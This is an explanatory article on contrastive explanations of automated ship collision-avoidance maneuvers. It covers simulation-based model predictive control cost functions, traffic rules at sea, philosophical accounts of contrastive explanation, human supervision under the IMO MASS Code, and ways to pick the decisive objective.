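# Contrastive Explanations of Automated Collision Avoidance Maneuvers

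## How does an automated ship choose an avoidance maneuver, and who supervises it?

A ship's collision avoidance system is a program that predicts where nearby vessels are heading and proposes a change of course or speed when one of them will come too close. A contrastive explanation says why the system proposed one maneuver rather than another, citing only the differences between the two. Researchers have built such explanations for ships, cars, mobile robots and schedules.

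A ship is following its planned route north, for example, when another vessel approaches from starboard (the right-hand side) on a course that will cross the route ahead. The collision avoidance system alerts the person on watch and proposes a turn to starboard, which would take the ship behind the other vessel. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which this person, the supervisor, then either approves the maneuver or takes over control of the ship. To decide well, the supervisor needs to know what the system has detected and why it proposes a starboard turn rather than the maneuver the supervisor had in mind.

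### The encounter and the rules that govern it

The numbers in this example are invented. Both vessels travel at 5 meters per second, about 10 knots. The other vessel is 1,000 meters east and 1,200 meters north of the ship, heading west. If neither changes course or speed, they will come within about 140 meters of each other after 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Navigators call this smallest distance the closest point of approach, or CPA. A 30-degree turn to starboard raises the CPA to about 540 meters, ignoring the time the turn takes. The same turn to the left, or port, raises it to only about 270 meters and takes the ship across the other vessel's bow. Each maneuver has its own trajectory, which is the ship's predicted path and speed over time. A planner (the program that proposes the maneuver) compares these trajectories.

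Besides keeping its distance, a ship must follow traffic rules, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs). *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the few that a planner mostly has to handle. In a head-on encounter, where two power-driven vessels approach on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both turn to starboard and pass each other port side to port side. In a crossing, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. It must act early and substantially to keep clear, preferably by passing behind. The other is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. The stand-on vessel may act if the give-way vessel evidently does not, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. Even then it should avoid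 turning to port, since the give-way vessel may by then be turning to starboard. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes.

Under a further rule, a ship should maneuver in ample time and by enough for other ships to notice, preferably by changing course rather than speed where there is room. A series of small corrections therefore does not satisfy the rule, even if it would keep the ships apart.

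In the example, the ship is the give-way vessel, so a navigator would expect it to turn to starboard and pass behind the other vessel. Many encounters are less clear. The rules are written for human mariners and contain few figures, so the planner's developers have to supply them. For example, the head-on rule does not define "nearly opposite" courses. According to Eriksen and colleagues, court decisions suggest that it means within about 6 degrees of exactly opposite. The planner described below allows 22.5 degrees in its test for head-on encounters.

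### How the planner arrives at a proposal

The planner that Jose and colleagues explain is a version of simulation-based model predictive control (SB-MPC). In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to predict the effects of possible commands over a limited period, carries out the start of the best plan, and then plans again. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro proposed a deliberately simple form of it for ships in 2016, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. Their planner simulates each command on a short list and takes the one that scores best, rather than running an elaborate numerical search.

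A mission planner gives the autopilot a route, as a series of waypoints, and a cruising speed. The path the ship would take by following this route is its nominal trajectory. The collision avoidance system can add an offset to the autopilot's course, change the propulsion command, or do both. Johansen and colleagues give a minimum set of 13 course offsets, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and four propulsion commands: nominal speed, slow forward, stop and full reverse. Together these make 52 combinations. One is the nominal behavior, with no offset and no change of speed, and the other 51 are possible evasive maneuvers.

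The planner then simulates all 52. For each one, a model of the ship computes how the hull would respond to rudder and propeller, allowing for wind and current, and produces one trajectory. These trajectories form the candidate set. The basic version holds each offset fixed for the whole simulated period. If the planner could change its command once along the way, the set would grow to 52² = 2,704. Johansen and colleagues note that more alternatives make for better maneuvers but take longer to compute. A small set also limits explanations, because the planner never compares maneuvers outside the 52, such as a turn of 20 degrees.

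Each simulation also needs a forecast of what the other vessels will do. The simplest forecast extends each vessel's path in a straight line from its latest position and velocity. This is often good enough over a short time, but Johansen and colleagues warn that in some scenarios it is "a poor and potentially dangerous assumption", because other ships maneuver too. They therefore test each candidate maneuver against several futures, for example with the other vessel's speed 1 meter per second higher or lower than forecast and its direction off by 3 degrees. In one crowded simulated crossing, the ship stopped and waited when these extra futures were included, but passed between the other vessels when they were not.

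Next, a cost function turns each trajectory into a number. Its most important part is collision risk. For a moment *t* in the simulated future, with *t*₀ as the present, Johansen and colleagues define a risk factor

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{|t-t_0|^{p}}\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d(t)}\right)^{q}$$

whenever the predicted distance *d* to the other vessel is no greater than a chosen safe distance, and zero otherwise. They suggest *q* = 4 and *p* = 1. Halving the distance then multiplies the risk by 16, while a danger twice as far off in time counts half as much. The planner multiplies this factor by the square of the relative speed, so that a fast collision costs more than a slow one.

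The planner treats risk as zero once the CPA reaches the safe distance, which can lead to choices a supervisor might not expect. Suppose the safe distance in the example is 500 meters. A starboard turn of 15 degrees gives a CPA of about 340 meters, which still carries some risk. A turn of 30 degrees gives about 540 meters and zero risk. A turn of 45 degrees would give about 730 meters but could not reduce the risk further. The penalty for leaving the planned course is proportional to the square of the offset, so it is 2.25 times as large at 45 degrees as at 30. If only risk and this penalty counted, the planner would never choose 45 degrees over 30, though a cautious navigator might.

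In the version that Jose and colleagues use, the cost function has seven parts:

- the risk of collision with other moving vessels;
- compliance with the COLREGs;
- a transition cost, which goes with the COLREGs cost;
- deviation from the speed that the autopilot calls for;
- deviation from the course that the autopilot calls for;
- change from the previous speed;
- change from the previous course.

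The last two costs make the ship's behavior steadier. Without them, the planner might switch between two nearly equal maneuvers from one moment to the next, and crews on other ships couldn't tell what the ship was doing. The original 2016 planner also had a cost for running aground, but Jose and colleagues left grounding hazards out of their scenarios. They treat the total cost as the sum of seven parts, each of which a person can understand separately. The 2016 formula instead took the highest combined cost of collision risk and rule violations at any one moment with any one vessel, then added the remaining costs.

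Finally, the planner compares the totals and proposes the trajectory with the lowest. Because it has evaluated every candidate, this is guaranteed to be the lowest total in the set, a guarantee many optimization methods can't provide. About every 5 seconds, the planner takes in new measurements, simulates the whole set and chooses again. For this reason, Jose and colleagues describe the trajectories as immediate decision steps rather than complete long-term maneuvers. A 30-degree turn on the supervisor's screen shows what the planner would command now if it had to hold that command, and the next run may well bring the ship back toward its route.

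Five seconds is not long enough for anyone to weigh a proposal, so Jose and colleagues run the planner ahead of time. They simulate the ship and its surroundings forward in 5-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, and they show the supervisor that decision before it is due. This gives the supervisor time to think, but it depends on predictions that become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

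### Objectives and constraints

Each of the seven costs represents an objective that the planner can trade off against others. A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be considered at all, however low its costs. Eriksen and colleagues use constraints in the part of their planner that lays out the route in advance. It encloses each fixed obstacle in an ellipse, and a route that enters the ellipse is not a solution, no matter how much energy it saves.

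SB-MPC has almost no hard constraints. Johansen and colleagues turned their constraints into penalties so that the planner can still pick the least bad option when a collision seems unavoidable. A planner that strictly prohibited collisions would have no maneuver to propose in that situation. The drawback is that a large enough improvement on other criteria can outweigh any penalty, including the one for breaking a traffic rule.

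The choice of maneuver depends on parameter values that someone set. Johansen and colleagues implement the crossing rule as a fixed penalty, which applies when a crossing vessel is on the starboard side and within a certain distance. They also generally penalize offsets to port more than offsets to starboard. In one of their simulations, several vessels cross from starboard, and the ship turns to starboard and lets them all pass on its port side, because a port turn would incur the penalty for three of them. In a similar simulation, the ship turns to port and passes in front of five of the six vessels. It incurs no penalty because all of them stay beyond the distance at which the planner applies the rule. A navigator who watched only the second simulation might wrongly conclude that the planner ignores the COLREGs.

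Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that the planner has many such settings, that they interact, and that choosing them raises economic, ethical and legal questions beyond the COLREGs. An explanation drawn from the cost function will reflect these settings, whether or not a good navigator would agree with them.

### Why a person stays in charge

Jose and colleagues expect people to supervise automated ships for the foreseeable future, so there would still be someone to explain maneuvers to. They consider the combination of perception at sea, ship motion and interpretation of the rules too difficult to leave to a program when there is a risk of collision or grounding. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, which sets technical standards for ships, describes an industry shift from early ideas of fully unmanned vessels toward supervised and remotely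 supported operation.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that even at the highest of the four levels of autonomy, with nobody on board, people still monitor the ship and act as a backup, usually from a center on shore. Some of these remote operators assess the situation continuously and decide for themselves whether to step in. Others stand by until the system requests help, and presumably have more to learn about the situation at that point.

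In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. One of its stated objectives is to "require human oversight and control", and its principles for software include a section on transparency and explainability. The code calls equipment "autonomous" if it can determine its own actions without human intervention under specified conditions, but it also defines an override, by which a person takes back control. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, as MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports.

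The code is currently voluntary. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Before then, governments are to gather experience with the voluntary code, and the committee's working group is due to start on a framework for that phase in December 2026. The committee postponed a Saudi proposal to add provisions on the interaction between people and automation to the code, and will consider it during the same phase. Regulators therefore have not yet settled how much a supervisor should be told, or in what form.

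### Seeing what the system does and knowing why

Jose and colleagues build on a distinction between transparency and explainability, which they credit to Mica Endsley's 2023 paper on teams of people and AI systems. Transparency means sharing what the system perceives and is doing, while explainability means making clear the objectives and reasoning behind its actions. Both support the supervisor's situational awareness, which means noticing what is around the ship, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The distinction is useful in practice, though usage varies, and Zhang and colleagues treat explainable AI and automation transparency as the same thing.

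In the crossing encounter, a transparent display would mark the other vessel on the chart, draw its predicted track and show the proposed course 30 degrees to starboard. A supervisor could then check that the system had not missed anything. But the display would not show whether the planner chose the turn to gain distance or to satisfy a traffic rule, or why it chose 30 degrees rather than the 45 a supervisor might have chosen. An explanation has to supply these reasons. Jose and colleagues do this by comparing the costs of two trajectories, and they tried the method with four experienced mariners.

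The "fact" is the maneuver the planner proposed, here the 30-degree turn to starboard. The "foil" is the alternative someone compares it with, such as holding course or turning by 45 degrees.

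## Why ask "why this maneuver rather than that one" instead of asking for every cause?

An exhaustive causal explanation of why a ship is about to turn to starboard would list every input, setting and calculation behind the proposed turn. Jose and colleagues instead give the supervisor a single objective on which the turn does better than one alternative. The case for this approach comes from philosophy and psychology. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An answer only needs to cite what differs between the event and that alternative, so it can leave out most of the causes and still be true.

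### The alternative behind a why-question

The psychologist Denis Hilton argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991) that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". One of his examples is why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the asker means "rather than defeating Japan by conventional means", the answer is that invading one Pacific island after another would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. If the asker means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer might be that in 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. The United States and Japan also had to be at war for the bombing to happen, but they would have been at war in a conventional campaign too, so the war doesn't explain the choice between bomb and invasion.

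Hilton thinks of an explanation as part of a conversation, so it should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims by being informative, relevant, clear and true as far as the speaker knows. Listing causes that the listener already takes for granted is neither informative nor relevant.

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, calls contrast perhaps the most important finding of his 2019 survey of more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other. People tend to ask why when an event surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected, so it shows the explainer which part they don't understand. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, used the survey to design explanations for programs that follow policies. In their summary, one person passes on enough information about the causes, and the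 other compares cases to work out which cause is the best explanation. The listener ultimately decides whether the explanation is good enough.

Hilton's claim that every why-question is contrastive is stronger than the ship case requires. A supervisor who expected the ship to slow down is asking a contrastive question even if some other why-questions are not contrastive. A remote operator whom the system has just called in may have no expectation yet and may just want to know what is going on, so a comparison of two maneuvers is less likely to help.

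### What the answer has to cite

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. He describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, reaching back to the driver's upbringing and beyond. The complete truth about this history would be the "whole explanation" of the crash, but nobody could know or convey it. Real explanations are always partial, and a "rather than" is one way to indicate which part someone wants. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. He also went because he liked places with good friends and good philosophy, but that would equally have been a reason to visit Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

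A cause passes Lewis's test if it would not also have been a cause of the alternative. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton shows that this test accepts too many causes. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would then no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, but it would still pass the test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

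Lipton proposed a stricter rule in 1990, the difference condition. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of ...". In one of his examples, Smith contracts paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill, but only if Jones did not have syphilis.

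Lipton's stricter rule makes a difference on a ship's display. In the crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn to starboard gives a CPA of about 540 meters, more than the safe distance of 500. Suppose the system gave this as its reason for turning 30 degrees rather than 45. The answer would pass Lewis's test, since the distance gained by the smaller turn would not have caused the larger one. But the larger turn also clears the safe distance, at about 730 meters, so under Lipton's rule a safe CPA can't be the reason for choosing the smaller turn.

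Miller writes the two accounts side by side. Let *H*<sub>P</sub> be the actual history of P, *H*<sub>not-Q</sub> the actual history of Q not happening, and *H*<sub>Q</sub> the history Q would have had. An arrow means "causes".

$$\text{Lewis:}\quad c \to P,\quad c \not\to Q,\qquad c \in H_P,\quad c \notin H_Q$$

$$\text{Lipton:}\quad c \to P,\quad c' \to Q,\qquad c \in H_P,\quad c' \notin H_{\text{not-}Q}$$

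Lewis takes the explanation to be the single event *c*, while Lipton, as Miller reads him, takes it to be the difference between *c* and a counterpart *c′* that would have caused Q but did not occur. If P is the 30-degree turn and Q is holding course, then *c* is the predicted CPA of 140 meters if the ship holds course, and *c′* is a CPA beyond the safe distance on that same course. The ship turns because the predicted distance is 140 meters rather than the 500 or more that the planner requires to hold course.

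Miller builds on Lipton's version with structural causal models. These consist of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on others, so one can change a variable and work out what follows. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had earlier defined an explanation as a fact that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event. Miller extends their definition to questions that have a foil. He acknowledges that he can't prove his model is the correct account of explanation, but he shows that it is consistent and applies it to examples in classification and planning.

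A cost-based planner suits this approach because its program already contains the equations. It also avoids two difficulties that Lipton left open. He had no general definition of a "corresponding" event, and his condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. A ship makes only one maneuver, but the planner has simulated both that maneuver and the alternative and computed the same seven costs for each, so the collision cost of one trajectory corresponds to the collision cost of the other. This holds only for foils in the candidate set.

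### Everything behind one starboard turn

An exhaustive explanation of the 30-degree turn would start with the sensor tracks, which give the position, course and speed of both vessels. It would add the planned route, the cruising speed, the planner's previous command and the model of the ship's response. It would also cover the forecasts of the other vessel's movement, including any alternative futures the planner tested. It would list 364 cost values, seven for each of the 52 candidate maneuvers, and more if each future has its own. Finally, it would need the formula and settings behind every cost, and the rule that the planner chooses the maneuver with the lowest total.

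All of this is finite, unlike the history of Lewis's car crash, and a computer could record it. The account becomes open-ended only when it goes beyond the computation to include why the developers chose a safe distance of 500 meters or why the ship was on that route.

Suppose the supervisor asks why the ship should turn 30 degrees to starboard rather than hold its course. The table compares the two maneuvers using the invented numbers from the crossing encounter. For simplicity, the comparison includes only collision risk and the penalty for leaving the planned course, and it treats turns as instantaneous.

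| Part of the exhaustive account | Same for both maneuvers? | Could a change in it make holding course cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured position of the other vessel | Yes | Yes. If it were 1,000 meters farther north, holding course would give a CPA of about 850 meters. |
| Forecast of the other vessel's path | Yes | Yes. If the planner expected it to turn 30 degrees to starboard, holding course would give about 540 meters. |
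| Safe distance, 500 meters | Yes | Yes. At 100 meters, holding course would carry no risk. |
| Weight of the penalty for leaving the course | Yes | Yes, if it were high enough. |
| Model of the ship's response | Yes | Yes, if the ship turned too slowly to gain much distance. |
| Costs of the other 50 candidates | They belong to neither | No |
| Predicted CPA | No: 140 meters holding course, 540 turning | Yes |
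| Change of course | No: none against 30 degrees | It already favors holding course. |

A contrastive explanation would give the supervisor only one row of this table, the predicted CPA. It would leave out the first five rows because they are the same for both maneuvers. It would also leave out the costs of the other 50 candidates because the supervisor didn't ask why none of them beat the turn.

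### Is the shorter answer better?

A contrastive explanation, which says why one action was chosen rather than another, can be much shorter than a full list of causes. Winikoff (2026) measured the difference in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, for programs that choose actions from stored goals, beliefs and preferences. In his example, a program fetches coffee from a kitchen that requires a staff card. The full explanation of why it took its own card has six parts, including that the colleague with the office coffee machine was out and that the program ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop. The explanation of why it took its own card rather than a colleague's has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff also compared the two kinds of explanation in 1,000 randomly generated decision structures. Once the full explanation had more than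 about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive one hardly increased.

He also tested whether people prefer the shorter answers, with 104 participants recruited online. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each system. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. They didn't rate either kind higher for quality or level of detail, but those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone.

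Neither kind of explanation raised trust above that of a group that saw no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put readers off. His results are some reason to keep explanations short. But the systems were working properly, so higher trust in them doesn't show that people would notice a bad decision.

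### Is "rather than" only "and not"?

In 1988 the philosopher Dennis Temple objected that contrastive questions are just ordinary questions about longer statements. "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P happened and Q did not, so on his view it means "Why P and not Q?" If he is right, the foil Q doesn't narrow the answer.

As Miller reports, Lipton replied that explaining "P and not Q" requires one explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the person wants. Lipton also considers a two-step version, which first explains P and then points out that P ruled out Q. This can't be how people explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, since Smith's illness didn't protect Jones.

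That example doesn't settle the question for ships, because a ship can't hold its course and turn at once, but another of Lipton's arguments does apply. If P ruled out every alternative, whatever explained P against one foil would explain it against all the others. But Johnson may have beaten Christie in a race because, of the two, only Johnson runs well at high altitude. That doesn't explain why Johnson beat Williams if Williams also runs well at high altitude. Likewise, the planner prefers a 30-degree turn to a 45-degree one because it stays closer to the route, but this can't be why it prefers the turn to holding course. Temple's reading would allow the same answer to both questions, that the 30-degree turn had the lowest cost of all 52 candidates. That answer is true, but a supervisor would learn nothing about the encounter from it.

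### When nobody states the alternative

A supervisor might ask only "Why starboard?". Lipton points out that such a question is often too vague to have a definite answer, because an event can fail to happen in many ways. The ship could have held its course, slowed down, turned to port or turned by a different angle, and the reason for choosing starboard may be different for each alternative.

When the foil is unstated, Winikoff combines the explanations for all the valid foils and leaves out a factor only if it would be left out for every one of them. This is cautious, but it loses some of the brevity that made contrastive explanations attractive. With 51 possible foils, a ship's supervisor could still receive much of the list that the question was supposed to shorten.

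A guess at the foil can also be wrong. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it. It omitted that the pancake was ready, since that was required either way. Participants preferred the full explanation there, possibly because they had never thought of throwing the pancake.

### Causes that both maneuvers share

The first five rows of the table show that a value can be the same for both maneuvers and still affect which one the planner chooses. The safe distance is 500 meters for both, so a list of their differences would omit it. But the planner turns instead of holding course partly because the safe distance is 500 meters and not 100, since that value determines how heavily it penalizes the difference in CPA.

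Lipton sees leaving out shared causes as an advantage. A contrastive question holds fixed everything the two cases have in common, even things the questioner doesn't know about. The remaining difference is then enough to account for the outcome, and he calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". The explanation of the starboard turn therefore holds provided the track, the forecast and the settings stay as they are. A supervisor who accepts the explanation also accepts these, perhaps without having seen them. If the sensors' estimate of the other vessel's speed is wrong, both trajectories contain the same error.

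A contrastive explanation can omit even the approaching vessel. For example, the reason for turning 30 degrees rather than 45 is that the smaller turn stays closer to the route. Someone who saw only this answer would not learn why the ship was turning at all. Jose and colleagues avoid this by always comparing the proposed maneuver with the nominal trajectory as well as with an alternative maneuver.

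### Who still needs the full record?

Accident investigators often need the causes that a comparison leaves out. In Lewis's crash, one person blames the bald tire, another the driver's drunkenness and another his upbringing. They can all agree on the causal history but look for different parts of it, such as the most blameworthy or the easiest to remedy. After a collision at sea, an investigator doesn't know in advance which comparison will matter. The planner might have chosen badly among its candidates, or chosen well from a wrong track. The investigator can check both possibilities with a log of every input, cost and setting, but not with a saved sentence about one foil.

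Developers can often recover shared causes by asking a different contrastive question. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from the bi-factual question "Why P but Q?", where both events happened, on different occasions. A developer might ask why the planner turns in an encounter where last month's version held its course. The tracks are the same in both runs, but the safe distance may have changed. If it did, that setting is now part of the answer, although it dropped out of the earlier comparison. The developer needs complete records of both runs to check. In 2021 Miller knew of no work on explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions, although a study of intensive-care clinicians had found that some wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms whose diagnoses might differ.

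A certifier has to judge how the planner will behave in encounters that have not happened yet, for which there is no fact or foil. This task is closer to what Lewis calls general explanation, which describes what the causal histories of many similar events have in common. For a planner, these common elements are the cost formulas, the settings and the conditions under which each penalty applies. Individual contrastive explanations can illustrate them, but a certifier can't reconstruct them from a handful of examples.

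### When several things differ

Lipton also doesn't settle what to cite when two cases differ in several ways. For example, a 30-degree turn to starboard keeps more distance from the other ship than the same turn to port, and it also complies with the traffic rule for crossings, so both differences favor starboard. If the foil is holding course, the differences conflict, because the turn increases the distance but takes the ship off its route. Jose and colleagues cite only the objective on which the proposal has the greatest advantage over the foil.

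The resulting answer is one-sided. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) came to see this as a weakness of contrastive explanation in general. He argues that it gives people evidence for the machine's recommendation and against every other option, so it does little to help them notice when another option is better. He would prefer systems that present the evidence for and against each option, sometimes without recommending any.

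Lipton's condition allows a system to also cite the objectives on which the foil does better. Miller's own proposal may be harder to use at sea. He intends it for infrequent decisions with time to explore the options, but the vessels in the example are less than four minutes from their closest approach.

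## How is the decisive objective found in the cost function?

The decisive objective is the one an explanation gives as the reason for choosing one maneuver over another. Jose and colleagues find it by subtracting the proposed maneuver's cost on each objective from the alternative's and picking the objective with the largest positive difference. This works well when one difference dominates. When several smaller differences together determine the choice, the explanation is true but leaves out reasons the choice depended on.

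### From two lists of costs to one reason

The explanation program runs after the planner has chosen and uses costs that the planner has already computed. It needs two trajectories from the candidate set, the fact τ* and the foil τ′. In symbols, the total cost φ of a trajectory in a situation *S* is the sum of the separate costs *f*, which together form the set *F*:

$$\phi(S,\tau)=\sum_{f\in F} f(S,\tau)$$

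The planner picks the lowest total, so no foil in the candidate set can be cheaper than the fact. If the fact is strictly cheaper, it must also be cheaper on at least one objective, because a sum can't be lower when none of its terms is. Jose and colleagues collect the objectives on which the fact is cheaper:

$$F_{\text{exp}}=\{f\in F \mid f(S,\tau^*)<f(S,\tau')\}$$

They define a contrastive explanation as one that uses this set to show why the system chose τ* over τ′. Under that definition, a system could cite every objective in the set. To avoid overloading the supervisor, Jose and colleagues select only one:

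$$f_{\text{exp}}=\underset{f\in F_{\text{exp}}}{\arg\min}\,\left[f(S,\tau^*)-f(S,\tau')\right]$$

The difference in brackets is negative for every objective in the set, so the minimum selects the largest reduction in cost. The saving on an objective, *s*<sub>f</sub>, is the foil's cost minus the fact's cost, which makes these reductions positive and easier to work with. The saving is negative where the foil does better. The savings on all objectives, including the negative ones, add up to the margin *m*, the amount by which the fact's total cost is below the foil's.

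The table gives invented costs for four maneuvers in a crossing encounter. To keep the example small, it leaves out the transition cost and the cost of changing speed.

| Maneuver | Collision risk | Traffic rules | Speed deviation | Course deviation | Course change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: turn to starboard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| B: keep course | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
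| C: turn to port | 2 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 26 |
| D: slow down | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The planner proposes the starboard turn. Compared with keeping course, the turn scores 38 lower on collision risk and 5 lower on traffic rules, but 9 higher on course deviation and 4 higher on course change, so its total cost is 30 lower. Collision risk has the largest reduction, so the explanation cites it.

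Compared with slowing down, the turn's cost is 7 lower for risk, 5 lower for rules and 3 lower for speed deviation, but again 13 higher for the two course objectives, so its total is only 2 lower. The selection rule picks collision risk here too, so the supervisor would see the same reason for a near tie as for a clear-cut choice.

### Turning a cost into something a navigator knows

A navigator cannot interpret a cost saving of 38, so Jose and colleagues pair costs with "cost measures", which the planner records while it computes the costs. The program puts the measure for the selected objective into a prewritten sentence. For the starboard turn compared with keeping course, the sentence might read, "Passes the other vessel at 540 meters instead of 140."

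Jose and colleagues list measures for only five of the seven costs.

| Cost | Measure for the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | CPA distance to the other vessel |
| COLREGs compliance | Number of the rule |
| Transition | "Transition behavior" |
| Deviation from the autopilot's speed | Speed offset |
| Deviation from the autopilot's course | Course offset |
| Change from the previous speed | None |
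| Change from the previous course | None |

"Transition behavior" is the least familiar of the five, and Jose and colleagues don't define it. *MPC-based Collision Avoidance Strategy for Existing Marine Vessel Guidance Systems* (2018) describes an earlier version of the planner, which uses transitional costs for avoidance maneuvers already under way. The cost in the newer version probably has a similar purpose. Navigators have customary units for distance and course but not for transition behavior.

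The two costs without a measure rarely matter when the foil is the nominal trajectory. An explanation concerns the planner's first departure from the autopilot's commands. Continuing with those commands would involve no change, so the proposal can't be lower than the foil on either cost.

They can matter when the foil is another maneuver, such as a 45-degree turn instead of a 30-degree turn. *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC* (Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen, 2020) gives a version of the cost function in which the penalties for leaving the course and for changing the previous offset both grow with the square of the angle. If the ship starts with no offset, the smaller turn lowers both penalties, and the one with the heavier weight always falls more. If a developer gave the penalty for changing the offset the heavier weight, the selection rule could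 pick an objective for which the program has no sentence. This would be easy to fix, since the course offset could serve as the measure for both objectives.

A measure can also move in the opposite direction from its cost, which is a harder problem. Collision risk in the formula of Johansen and colleagues depends on time and relative speed as well as distance. Suppose the safe distance is 500 meters and two trajectories have the same relative speed. The first passes the other vessel at 300 meters after 100 seconds, and the second passes it at 290 meters after 200 seconds. The second has about 43 percent less risk at its closest point, although it passes 10 meters closer. If the risk term fell more than any other cost, the supervisor would read that the maneuver was chosen because it passes at 290 meters instead of 300. Before showing the sentence, a program could check that the measure improved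 along with the cost.

### Three definitions of "decisive"

The largest saving is one possible definition of a decisive objective. Another comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent typically learns a single number for each action in each situation, the Q-value, which estimates the total future reward. The Q-value doesn't show what that reward consists of, so it doesn't show whether a car in a racing game swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

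Reward decomposition splits the reward into meaningful types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game, and learns a separate Q-value for each. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first used such splits to speed up learning, and Erwig and colleagues applied them to explanation in 2018. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an action by its expected reward, particularly through reward decomposition.

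*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) explains why an agent prefers action *a*₁ to action *a*₂ by subtracting the Q-values of *a*₂ from those of *a*₁ for each reward type. The result, called a reward difference explanation, corresponds to the list of savings for two ship maneuvers, except that an agent maximizes reward while the planner minimizes cost.

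A full list of differences can be long. The reward in one version of the computer game Dota 2, for instance, adds up more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation. In terms of costs, let *d* be the sum of all the amounts by which the fact does worse than the foil. The main part of the explanation is the smallest set *M* of objectives whose savings together exceed *d*:

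$$\min_{M\subseteq F}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{f\in M}s_f>d$$

The program finds this set by adding savings from the largest down until their sum exceeds *d*. Compared with keeping course, the saving of 38 on risk alone exceeds the disadvantages of 13, so the set contains only risk. Compared with slowing down, the savings on risk and rules total 12, which is not enough. Adding the saving of 3 on speed brings the sum to 15, so the set needs all three.

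Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set to show why the first can't be any smaller. It contains the fewest disadvantages that together exceed the first set's savings after its smallest member is removed. In the comparison with slowing down, that member is speed, and the remaining savings are 12. Course deviation adds only 9 to the cost, so the second set also needs the 4 from course change. The complete explanation then covers all five objectives and is no shorter than the list of differences. They acknowledge that the method doesn't shorten the explanation when the preference depends on every reason.

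A third definition calls an objective pivotal if its saving is larger than the margin, so that without that saving the foil would have a lower cost than the fact. Against keeping course, the margin is 30, so only risk is pivotal, since its saving of 38 exceeds the margin and a saving of 5 does not. Against slowing down, the margin is 2, so risk, rules and speed are all pivotal.

The last column of the next table shows another way the definitions can differ. If keeping course had a rules cost of 30 instead of 5, the turn would save 38 on risk and 30 on rules, with a margin of 55. Neither saving exceeds the margin because either one alone would be enough to favor the turn.

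| Definition | Turn rather than keep course | Turn rather than slow down | Turn rather than keep course, if keeping course had a rules cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest saving | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| Smallest sufficient set | Risk | Risk, rules, speed | Risk |
| Pivotal | Risk | Risk, rules, speed | None |

The definitions are closely related. The margin is the sum of all positive savings minus *d*. An objective is therefore pivotal exactly when the other positive savings add up to less than *d*:

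$$s_f>m\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_{g\neq f,\;s_g>0}s_g<d$$

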